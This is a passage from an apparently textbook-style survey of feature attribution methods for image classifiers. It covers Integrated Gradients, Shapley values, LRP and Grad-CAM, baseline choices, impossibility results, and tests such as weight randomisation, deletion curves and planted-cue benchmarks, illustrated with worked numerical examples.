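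φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With the baseline (0, 0), both pixels have brightness α a fraction α of the way along the line. Each gradient is therefore α, which averages 0.5 over the line, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5). For the output that levelled off, the method gives the pixel the full 0.993. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with about 20 to 300 points.

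Shapley values come from a rule published in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. For a picture, start with the baseline, restore the pixels one at a time in random order and note how much each one raises the output. A pixel's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S ranges over all sets of pixels that exclude i, |S| is the number of pixels in S, d is the total number of pixels, and v(S) is the output when only the pixels in S have been restored. In the example, the pixel restored first adds 0 and the pixel restored second adds 1. Each pixel is restored first in half of the orders, so the values are again (0.5, 0.5).

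Integrated Gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. For x₁² × x₂, Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, while Shapley values are still 0.5 each. Exact Shapley values are impractical for images, because even an image divided into only 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ subsets of patches. SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, usually approximates them from a sample of subsets.

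### Working backwards through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score, which it calls relevance, and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where xᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and R is relevance. Suppose a unit receives activations of 3 and 4 with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, so its inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2. If the unit has a relevance of 10, they receive 3.6 and 6.4. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

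Contributions can cancel and leave a denominator close to zero, so a common version of the rule adds a small constant to the denominator. Using this version throughout a network of max(0, …) units without constant terms gives the same map as gradient times input. The basic rule applies only to weighted sums, so it doesn't cover a network that multiplies its two pixels. DeepLIFT works backwards in a similar way, but it distributes the difference between the network's response to the picture and its response to a baseline.

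Grad-CAM stops at a late convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. For each channel k, with activations Aₖ across the image, it averages the gradient of the category score over all positions to get a weight αₖ. The map is then

max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

If two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the map's value at a position where their activations are 4 and 5 is the weighted sum, 2 − 1 = 1. At a position with activations of 1 and 5, the sum is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is replaced with 0 because it is negative. The map is coarse because the layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels.

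Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can also remove information. Suppose the only active channel has an activation of 2 at both of its positions, with a gradient of 1 at one and −1 at the other. The average gradient is 0, so the map is blank. HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying activations and gradients position by position, which gives 2 and −2.

### What the baseline changes

If the baseline for the two-pixel example is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), it differs from the picture only in the second pixel, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give that pixel all the credit. The table shows the results for both baselines, with p = 0.5 for RISE.

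| Method | What it measures | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change in a pixel, per unit of change | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | The same, multiplied by brightness | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion | Drop in output when one pixel takes its baseline value | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| RISE | Average output when a pixel is visible | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
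| Integrated Gradients | Share of the change along a straight line from the baseline | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley values | Average contribution when pixels return in random order | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

All of these attributions are correct for what each method measures. The first pixel gets a 0 because its brightness is the same in the picture and the baseline, and the network may still depend on it.

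With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of 0, so a map for a photograph of a black dog can omit its darkest fur even if the network relies on it. Other common baselines are a blurred copy of the photograph, the average of the training images (a plain grey for ImageNet) and a random sample of training images, in which case the researcher averages the resulting maps. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which switching from a black to an average baseline reversed the sign of most attributions. They regard this dependence on the baseline as a fault only if a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the map as the only correct one.

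Replacing pixels can also produce pictures unlike any the network saw in training. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally common. The usual form of SHAP replaces missing pixels with values from other training images regardless of the pixels still present, so it runs the network on pictures that never occur in training, such as (1, 0). A conditional form uses only values that fit the remaining pixels. But for a network that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, the usual form correctly gives Shapley values of (0.5, 0) for the picture (1, 1), while the conditional form gives (0.25, 0.25) because x₁ can be inferred from x₂.

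### Completeness and linearity

Researchers often defend a method by its axioms, which are properties it guarantees for every network and picture. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

With several baselines, f(x′) becomes the model's average output over them. If a photograph has a dog score of 9 and the baseline has a score of 1, the attributions must add up to 8, the full difference between the two scores. The gradient fails this requirement in the two-pixel example, where its attributions add up to 2 instead of 1.

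*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines linearity for outputs that are a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel. A linear method gives each pixel the attribution it would get from its own function alone. A broader version requires the map for the sum of any two outputs to equal the sum of their maps. Linearity is appealing because it lets researchers explain a complicated output by explaining its parts.

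Shapley values are the only rule that has completeness, the broader form of linearity and two further properties: pixels with identical roles get equal attributions, and a pixel that never changes the output gets 0. Integrated Gradients is complete because adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change. This works for any path from the baseline to the picture, but the path determines how the total is divided among the pixels. In the example, brightening the first pixel and then the second gives attributions of (0, 1), and the reverse order gives (1, 0). Shapley values average these two results, while Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal path, brightening both pixels together.

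### Why the attributions can be no better than a guess

People often use attributions to predict how a change to the input would affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse two such tasks. The first is recourse, which means finding out whether raising or lowering an input would raise the output. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether improving their credit score would help their application. The second is detecting spurious features, which means finding out whether an input that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affects the output at all.

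Raising an input with a positive attribution doesn't always raise the output, and an input with an attribution of 0 can still affect it. The four functions in the table show this for a single pixel with a brightness of 0.5 and a baseline of 0. Each function is linear between the points listed, and any complete method must give the pixel an attribution of f(0.5) − f(0).

| Function | f(0) | f(0.4) | f(0.5) | f(0.6) | Attribution | Gradient at 0.5 |
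|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rise, then fall | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Rise, then flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fall, then rise | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The first three functions have the same attribution, but slightly brightening the pixel raises the output of one, lowers the output of another and has no effect on the third. Near 0.5, the fourth function behaves like the one that rises steadily, but its attribution is 0.

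Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible for any pair of behaviours near the picture. For each behaviour and each possible attribution, they construct a network that has both. The network is a sum of single-pixel functions like those in the table. Linearity lets them treat each pixel separately, and completeness determines that pixel's attribution. They then adjust the pixel's function near the baseline, away from the picture, to get any attribution they want.

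The theorem concerns anyone who sees only the attributions and has to choose between two behaviours. Let a be the lowest probability of a correct answer among networks with one behaviour, and b the lowest among networks with the other. For every complete and linear method,

a + b ≤ 1

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule for reading attributions from Integrated Gradients or the usual form of SHAP can guarantee anything better than random guessing. They expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but have not proved one.

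The theorem has two main conditions. Some of the baseline's values must lie outside the range of changes the user asks about, as black usually does. The set of possible networks must also include functions made of straight pieces, like those in the table. Networks of max(0, …) units meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and the usual methods identify their behaviour correctly.

The gradient does not satisfy completeness or depend on a distant baseline, and it distinguishes the behaviours in the table near 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether a small enough change in a pixel affects the output. It can still fail for larger changes, as it did when the output levelled off.

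### How often the worst case occurs

Like the theorem about feature visualizations, this is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave like these functions. Bilodeau and colleagues try to show that errors are also common among simple functions, such as f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They claim that the attribution's sign wrongly predicts the direction of a small change's effect at least a quarter of the time.

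This holds if the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The attribution is then 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. However, the proof requires the baseline values to average 0, a condition missing from the published statement. With a fixed baseline of 0.9, which meets the stated conditions, the signs differ only about 1% of the time.

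Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about trained networks. For each of five tabular datasets and three small-image datasets, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on nearly all tasks. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

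The image experiments tested randomly chosen pixels individually, ten at a time. People usually read a heatmap by region, and a region may have a clear effect on the output even if no single pixel in it does. The theorem also applies to groups of pixels, so reading by region doesn't restore the guarantee, but the experiments didn't measure how often such readings are wrong.

### Asking the network directly

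Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on the changed inputs. To find out whether a watermark matters, for example, a researcher can vary its brightness and see whether the output moves. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of brightness, and the researcher wants to detect a change of at least ε when the brightness varies over a range δ. With n random trials, the chance of detecting a real dependence is

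1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect a dependence on one pixel about 92% of the time. But a watermark of ten pixels, any combination of which might matter, needs roughly 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The researcher also has to know L, which is difficult for a large network.

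Occlusion is a query of this kind that takes little compute. It shows exactly how the model's output changes when a region turns grey, but not how it would change if the region became slightly brighter. Methods that search for the most informative mask use fewer queries than random trials, though Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has established which questions these methods can reliably be used to answer.

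### Rebuilding attribution from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the axioms themselves are too restrictive. Their proof combines completeness for a fixed baseline, the broader form of linearity and the requirement that a pixel the network ignores gets 0. For a smooth function, these force the attributions to take the form

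φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + remainder

where ∇f is the gradient, x₀ is any chosen point and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. With a black baseline and x₀ at the picture, the first term is gradient times input. In the two-pixel example it is (1, 1), and the remainder is (−0.5, −0.5) for Integrated Gradients.

The remainder can therefore be as important as the main term. If the method's attributions also change only gradually when the function changes, the remainder is at most KdM/2, where K limits how much the attributions change, d is the number of pixel values and M measures how sharply the function curves. This bound is 0 for a linear function, but a photograph has so many pixel values that the bound is loose unless the curvature is tiny. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the argument to max(0, …) networks by smoothing their corners, but the curvature there becomes very large. The theorem explains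 why complete methods resemble gradient times input on nearly linear networks, but it doesn't guarantee a close match on others.

The proposed alternative keeps only linearity. It starts with functions that output 1 inside a box of possible inputs and 0 outside, and lets the researcher decide what attribution each pixel should get for such a function. Any continuous function is approximately a sum of many such boxes, so adding up their attributions gives those of the whole network. One natural choice for two pixels leads to

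φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

which is the average output when the first pixel stays fixed and the other takes every brightness equally often. For x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), this gives (0.5, 0.5) without a baseline.

This choice also has drawbacks. For the network that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, it gives (1, 0.5), so the irrelevant pixel gets a positive score, as it can with RISE. With only one pixel, the attribution is the output, which is 0.5 for all four functions in the earlier table. The method isn't complete, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it, but this version still can't distinguish the four functions. The framework would also allow f(0.6) − f(0.4), which distinguishes the rising, falling and flat functions near 0.5. Computing this difference amounts to querying the network directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

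Taimeskhanov and Garreau replace the choice of a baseline with a choice of how to weight all possible inputs. They don't claim that this exempts their method from the theorem, and they concede that in general no weighting is best for every network. Their method for finding a good weighting also requires knowing in advance which inputs matter.

### Reporting the choices behind a map

Sarpong and Commey accept that every method depends on assumptions and ask researchers to report them. Their taxonomy classifies methods by five choices: what it means for a pixel to be absent, the baseline, the path, the distribution of altered pictures and the rule for passing relevance backwards. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement reveals something about the network only if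 the methods make the same choices.

The impossibility theorem concerns what someone can infer from attributions. It would still apply if every complete and linear method produced the same map, so it does not show that methods must disagree. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a different result, that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

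The survey's ten-item checklist requires researchers to report:

1. the network and the exact output they explain, such as a category score or a probability;
2. what counts as an input feature, and any smoothing or rescaling of the map;
3. the baseline;
4. what replaces missing inputs;
5. the path or sampling method;
6. which axioms hold;
7. the number of samples or steps, and the random seeds;
8. the result of at least one randomisation check;
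9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. known failures that might apply.

These details would let a reader reproduce a map and see, for example, that a black dog has low attributions because the baseline was black. They would not justify predicting how changing the picture would affect the output. Sarpong and Commey say that, without strong further assumptions, no standard method supports the claim that raising an input by one unit would change the output by that input's attribution.

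## Testing attribution maps by randomising the network or removing pixels

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a photograph and a normally trained network. If the map for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, the method may be wrong, or the network may rely on grass. A plausible map is also weak evidence that the method is right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several maps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. The edge drawings closely resembled some of the maps and highlighted parts of the image that seemed relevant to the predicted category. Except in artificial cases where a researcher sets the answer in advance, tests can only check for properties that a correct map should have.

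### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

A map that explains a network's answers should change when the network's weights do. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this using Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the first layer, and compared the new map with the original after each stage. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

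"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests attribution maps on networks trained with shuffled labels. Small networks for classifying digits and clothing memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their maps therefore shouldn't highlight the features that identify a category.

| Method | Scrambled weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
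| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the digit remains visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the randomisation tests and that guided backpropagation fails. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) later reported a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when early layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation still fails in the corrected code, because its maps stay the same when only the last layer is randomised.

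For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result of the randomisation test depends on how the researcher compares the maps. The rank correlation between signed attributions fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation between absolute values stayed high because both methods multiply gradients by pixel brightness. Suppose four pixels of a digit have brightnesses (0, 0, 1, 1), and scrambling changes their gradients from (0.5, −0.3, 0.4, −0.6) to (−0.2, 0.7, −0.5, 0.3). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.4, −0.6) before and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.3) after. Both nonzero values have changed sign, yet both maps show the digit on an empty background. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that every method that satisfies the usual axioms may share this weakness, since those axioms force the maps towards gradient times input.

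Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can show edges. In a network with one convolutional layer whose outputs are summed, a pixel's gradient depends only on the weights and on which of the surrounding units are active. In a flat area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, so the gradient changes too.

### Why guided backpropagation survives

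Nie, Zhang and Patel proved that in a simple network with random weights, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input picture, whichever category the researcher wants to explain (*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, 2018).

For example, suppose a patch of two pixels is (1, 1), and four units are active on it, two with weights (1, 0) and two with weights (0, 1). In each pair, one unit raises the dog score by its activation and the other lowers it by the same amount. The gradient of the dog score adds all four contributions, which cancel to (0, 0). Guided backpropagation discards the two negative contributions and returns (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which is the patch itself. For a cat score with all the signs reversed, it keeps the other two contributions and again returns (1, 1).

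With random weights, the cancellation is imperfect and the gradient looks like noise. Recovering the picture requires many units, but for 3×3 colour filters, on the order of a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In trained networks, early filters respond mainly to edges and discard flat patches, so guided backpropagation recovers something closer to a line drawing.

Sixt and colleagues found a related fault in methods that pass only positive contributions backwards, including a popular version of LRP. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a table of numbers that are never negative, and repeated multiplication of this kind pulls different starting points together. Suppose each of two units passes 0.6 of its relevance to one unit in the layer below and 0.4 to the other, in mirror image:

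| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers the category has almost no influence on the map. Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 by comparing the maps for the correct category and a random one on 200 images. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method they tested whose maps still depended on the category, apparently because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps also became insensitive to the category.

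The fault is hard to see in datasets with one main object per picture, because a map that marks the object looks right for the correct category. Sixt and colleagues add that the fault may do little harm where local detail is enough, as in brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends such methods more broadly, on the grounds that their maps show the input information the network uses for its decision. Even if that is correct, a map that looks the same for "cat" and "dog" can't explain why the network chose one over the other.

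### What scrambling leaves unchanged

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on tests that randomise the network's weights. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 patches that each map ranked highest, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, these methods found patches that mattered more to the output than those found by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP, but their arguments can be checked independently.

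They first object to the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.8 and C is negligible, the factor is 1.6/2 = 0.8. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is 0 and so is the factor. A method that returned noise would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success in this test.

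The second objection is that a randomised network keeps some of its old behaviour, and a faithful map should reflect that. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whatever its weights. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish still stood out in the LRP maps, while the lake and the grass stayed blank.

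Strong activations also tend to remain important when weights are randomised. For example, ten units with an activation of 10 and ten with an activation of 1 might all feed one unit through random weights that average zero. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of the original signal. Scrambling one late layer of ResNet-34 left the scores for the 1,000 categories strongly correlated with the originals, so an attribution map that changed completely would have been wrong.

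Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomising the network affects a map at all, but that it shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. They suggest measuring change only in the pixels that the early layers respond to, or leaving out what passes through skip connections, but concede that such corrections are hard to define for networks in general. They also cite work in which the same method passed or failed depending on the task and the network.

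These objections don't answer Sixt and colleagues' criticism of certain methods. Comparing maps for two categories leaves the network intact and changes only the score being explained. Two categories may well depend on some of the same pixels, but that doesn't explain nearly identical maps.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal tests alter the picture and leave the network unchanged. In the deletion test, a researcher removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted category. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. With a good map, the probability falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion, so the area under the probability curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

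Suppose a photograph has four regions of equal size. A network gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 when all four are removed. The ear adds 0.4, the snout 0.3, the body 0.1 and the grass nothing. An attribution map ranks the regions in that order.

| Share removed or restored | Probability, deletion | Probability, insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
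| 100% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Connecting the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.325 for deletion and 0.675 for insertion. Many researchers report the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is 0.35 here and −0.35 for a map with the reverse ranking. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution in video networks, points out that removing the lowest-ranked regions first would add no information, because it leaves the same pictures as insertion in the opposite order.

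The test assumes that the probability falls because evidence has been removed, but the network may instead be reacting to the grey patches, which are unfamiliar to it. Suppose that any grey patch lowers the dog probability to 0.1. Every ranking then has a deletion area of 0.2, even one that puts the grass first, and this looks better than the accurate map's 0.325. The insertion area is also 0.2, and the difference of 0 between the two shows that the ranking had no effect. A random ranking is a useful control because it would get the same scores in this case. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) included one in its test of 200 images, and its Grad-CAM maps clearly did better.

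The result also depends on choices unrelated to the map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists the size of the removed patches, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the probability of the predicted category or the correct one. *READ* tries two kinds of removal. One fills the missing regions with the average of the video clip, and the other drops their tokens, so the network processes a shorter sequence. Dropping tokens avoids artificial patches, though incomplete sequences may be just as unlike the network's training data.

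Some recent methods optimise these scores directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce rankings that do well on deletion and insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) produces maps by optimising the difference between the two areas, and also measures how its scores change with the way pixels are removed. A good score is weaker evidence when the method was built to achieve it.

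*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) constructs maps with the best possible insertion curve, then examines the network's hidden layers. A high score shows that the retained pixels are sufficient for the answer, but the network may compute that answer differently than it does from the whole photograph. The paper calls this pathway rerouting. Geirhos and colleagues raised a similar problem with feature visualizations.

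### Retraining on what is left

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid testing a classifier on pictures unlike those it was trained on. As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, the researcher removes the highest-ranked share of pixels from every training image and trains a new classifier on what remains. Because this classifier has been trained on pictures with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information.

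*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recounts that several methods came close to random rankings in ROAR. Sixt and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly, both worse than random. ROAR therefore doesn't distinguish Integrated Gradients, whose maps depend on the later layers, from guided backpropagation, whose maps barely do.

The retrained classifier is also a different network from the one the map explains. If the original network recognises dogs only by their ears, an accurate map marks the ears. With the ears removed, a new network can learn to use snouts and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the correct map a poor score. ROAR measures whether the marked pixels hold information that the rest of the picture lacks, which depends more on the dataset than on the original network.

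Filling every gap with the same value causes another problem. If a map traces a dog precisely, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole that the new classifier can learn to recognise, so accuracy would stay high because the map was good. ROAD, a later test, replaces the missing pixels with values meant to keep the picture close to the training images. If these values reconstruct the picture too well, they could restore the evidence that the researcher wanted to remove.

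Another solution is to train the classifier on partly masked pictures from the start. The masked test pictures then resemble its training data, so the researcher can explain and test the same network. However, the results apply only to classifiers trained this way, and masking may itself teach a network to rely on more of the picture.

### Stability under small changes

A further test is whether similar images get similar maps. Changes too small for people to see can alter an image's map considerably, even when the predicted category stays the same. One common measure, sensitivity, is the largest difference between an image's map and the maps of nearby training images in the same predicted category.

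Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that two pictures may look alike to people while the network responds to them very differently, in which case their maps ought to differ. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel made the network misclassify about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. Their own measure averages the distance between maps,

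OSR(x) = E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖

where g is the map and x̃ is a picture close to x whose score for the predicted category differs from that of x by at most δ. A separate image generator, trained for each picture on about 1,500 copies of it, supplies the similar pictures.

Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained networks with poorly trained ones on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. On the small photographs, where the two networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate, sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients last for the better network and fourth for the worse one. The new measure ranked all the methods in the same order for both networks. Kiourti and colleagues take this as a sign that it measures the method rather than the network. This is suggestive, but a method could be more stable on one network than on another, and a measure that never showed this would miss a real difference.

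The formula also compares raw attributions, so dividing a method's attributions by ten would make the method look ten times as robust without changing how it ranks pixels. As printed, the generator's training penalty disappears only when the category score has fallen by δ or more, which pushes the generated pictures towards or past the limit of what counts as similar. Kiourti and colleagues report that the pictures nevertheless stayed within that limit.

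They also measured fidelity by replacing random sets of pixels with a baseline and correlating the fall in the output with the sum of the removed attributions. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust and had higher fidelity. SmoothGrad's averaging makes its maps more stable, but it may also remove detail that the output depends on.

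### Why the rankings conflict

Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful.

| Test | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled weights, signed values | Changes almost at once | Hardly changes |
| Scrambled weights, absolute values | Remains similar | Hardly changes |
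| Blurring the highest-ranked patches | Worse of the two | Better of the two |
| Removing pixels and retraining | Worse than random | Worse than random |

Some of this conflict is expected, because the tests measure different things. Guided backpropagation tends to recover the edges of objects, and blurring the edges of the main object usually harms a classifier. A map can therefore mark important patches without depending much on the later layers. Such a map would be much less useful for a picture of a dog beside a cat, because it would mark both animals whether it was explaining "dog" or "cat".

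Removal tests also give conflicting results. Integrated Gradients did poorly when Binder and colleagues blurred whole patches, but well on the fidelity measure of Kiourti and colleagues. The fidelity test removes scattered pixels and compares the output with a sum of attributions, which favours methods like Integrated Gradients whose attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline. Removing the top patches favours methods that locate a few important regions.

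*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the scrambling test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. It is not sufficient, since random noise passes. A method that gave every picture the same map would be perfectly robust, and one trained on deletion curves may do well on them while revealing little about the hidden layers. Failing the scrambling test doesn't always discredit a method, because scrambling may have left the relevant part of the network's behaviour intact. Using several tests on the same maps excludes the simplest ways to pass a single test without explaining the network. Noise does no better than a random ranking when pixels are removed, and a fixed map fails the scrambling test because it doesn't change when the weights do.

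## Testing explanations against planted answers

Randomisation and removal tests have no correct attribution map to compare against. A researcher can create one by planting a cue in the pictures, or an association in the network, so that they know the evidence behind the answer. But a network may ignore a planted cue and reach the right answer some other way.

### Making the network depend on the cue

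Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays while a general hospital doesn't. The stamp predicts cancer, but a classifier might still rely only on tumours, and a map that ignored the stamp would then be right. Their procedure for two categories removes this ambiguity in two steps:

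1. Keep each picture's label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other category. Without a new cue, no classifier can now expect an accuracy above max(r, 1 − r).
2. Add a cue that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every positive picture.

With r = 0.5, each label is as random as a coin toss, and only the cue predicts it. A classifier that ignored the cue would have less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of getting 190 of 200 test pictures right.

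The network may also use the absence of a cue. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can use only the top and classify a picture as negative when there is no watermark there. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to either place as correct.

Researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of easily confused bird species, each with one of five planted cues: blurring around the edge of the picture, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise, or a watermark. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all the attribution should fall in the region of the cue, but none of the five methods tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture, where a random map would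 place 40%.

The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the evidence. SHAP gave more attribution to watermarks in larger fonts, while the other combinations of method and cue showed no consistent trend. SHAP's trend is a drawback because people need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

For some cues, however, 100% is the wrong target. Suppose half the photographs have a brightness of 0.5 throughout and the other half 0.3, and the cue dims the centre by 0.2. A centre at 0.3 could belong to a dimmed bright photograph or an untouched dark one, and only the surroundings distinguish them. The surroundings carry no information about the label on their own, but the network needs them to interpret the centre. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. An accurate map could reasonably give the surroundings some attribution, which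 Zhou and colleagues would count as an error.

### Objects pasted into scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) tests the weaker requirement that an object should receive more attribution in a network that needs it than in one that doesn't. Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, making 100,000 pictures. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to chance and raised the scene network's from 94.0% to 95.5%.

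Yang and Kim use three scores:

- the average attribution to the object in the object network, minus that in the scene network;
- how often the scene network's map gives the object less attribution than the scenery it covers;
- how often a region's attribution changes by less than 10% when they add a dog-like pattern, optimised to leave the network's outputs almost the same.

Grad-CAM did well on all three tests. The plain gradient did well on the last two, but its maps differed little between the two networks. Most other methods gave the added dog pattern much more attribution in over 80% of pictures. Guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges regardless of how much the dog mattered.

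The last score can penalise a correct map. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two pixel values. Changing the picture from (0, 1) to (1, 1) leaves the output at 1, but the first pixel alone is now enough to produce that output. With a black baseline, the first pixel's Shapley value rises from 0 to 0.5, which is reasonable, but the score would count the change as a mistake.

In another experiment, Yang and Kim varied how many kinds of scene contained a dog. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests during training, removing them lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in every kind of scene, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Zhou and colleagues object that the network could have recognised the forests from their scenery alone. It had never seen a bamboo forest without a dog, so it may have made errors because the pictures were unfamiliar rather than because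 it relied on dogs.

### Artificial birds and grids

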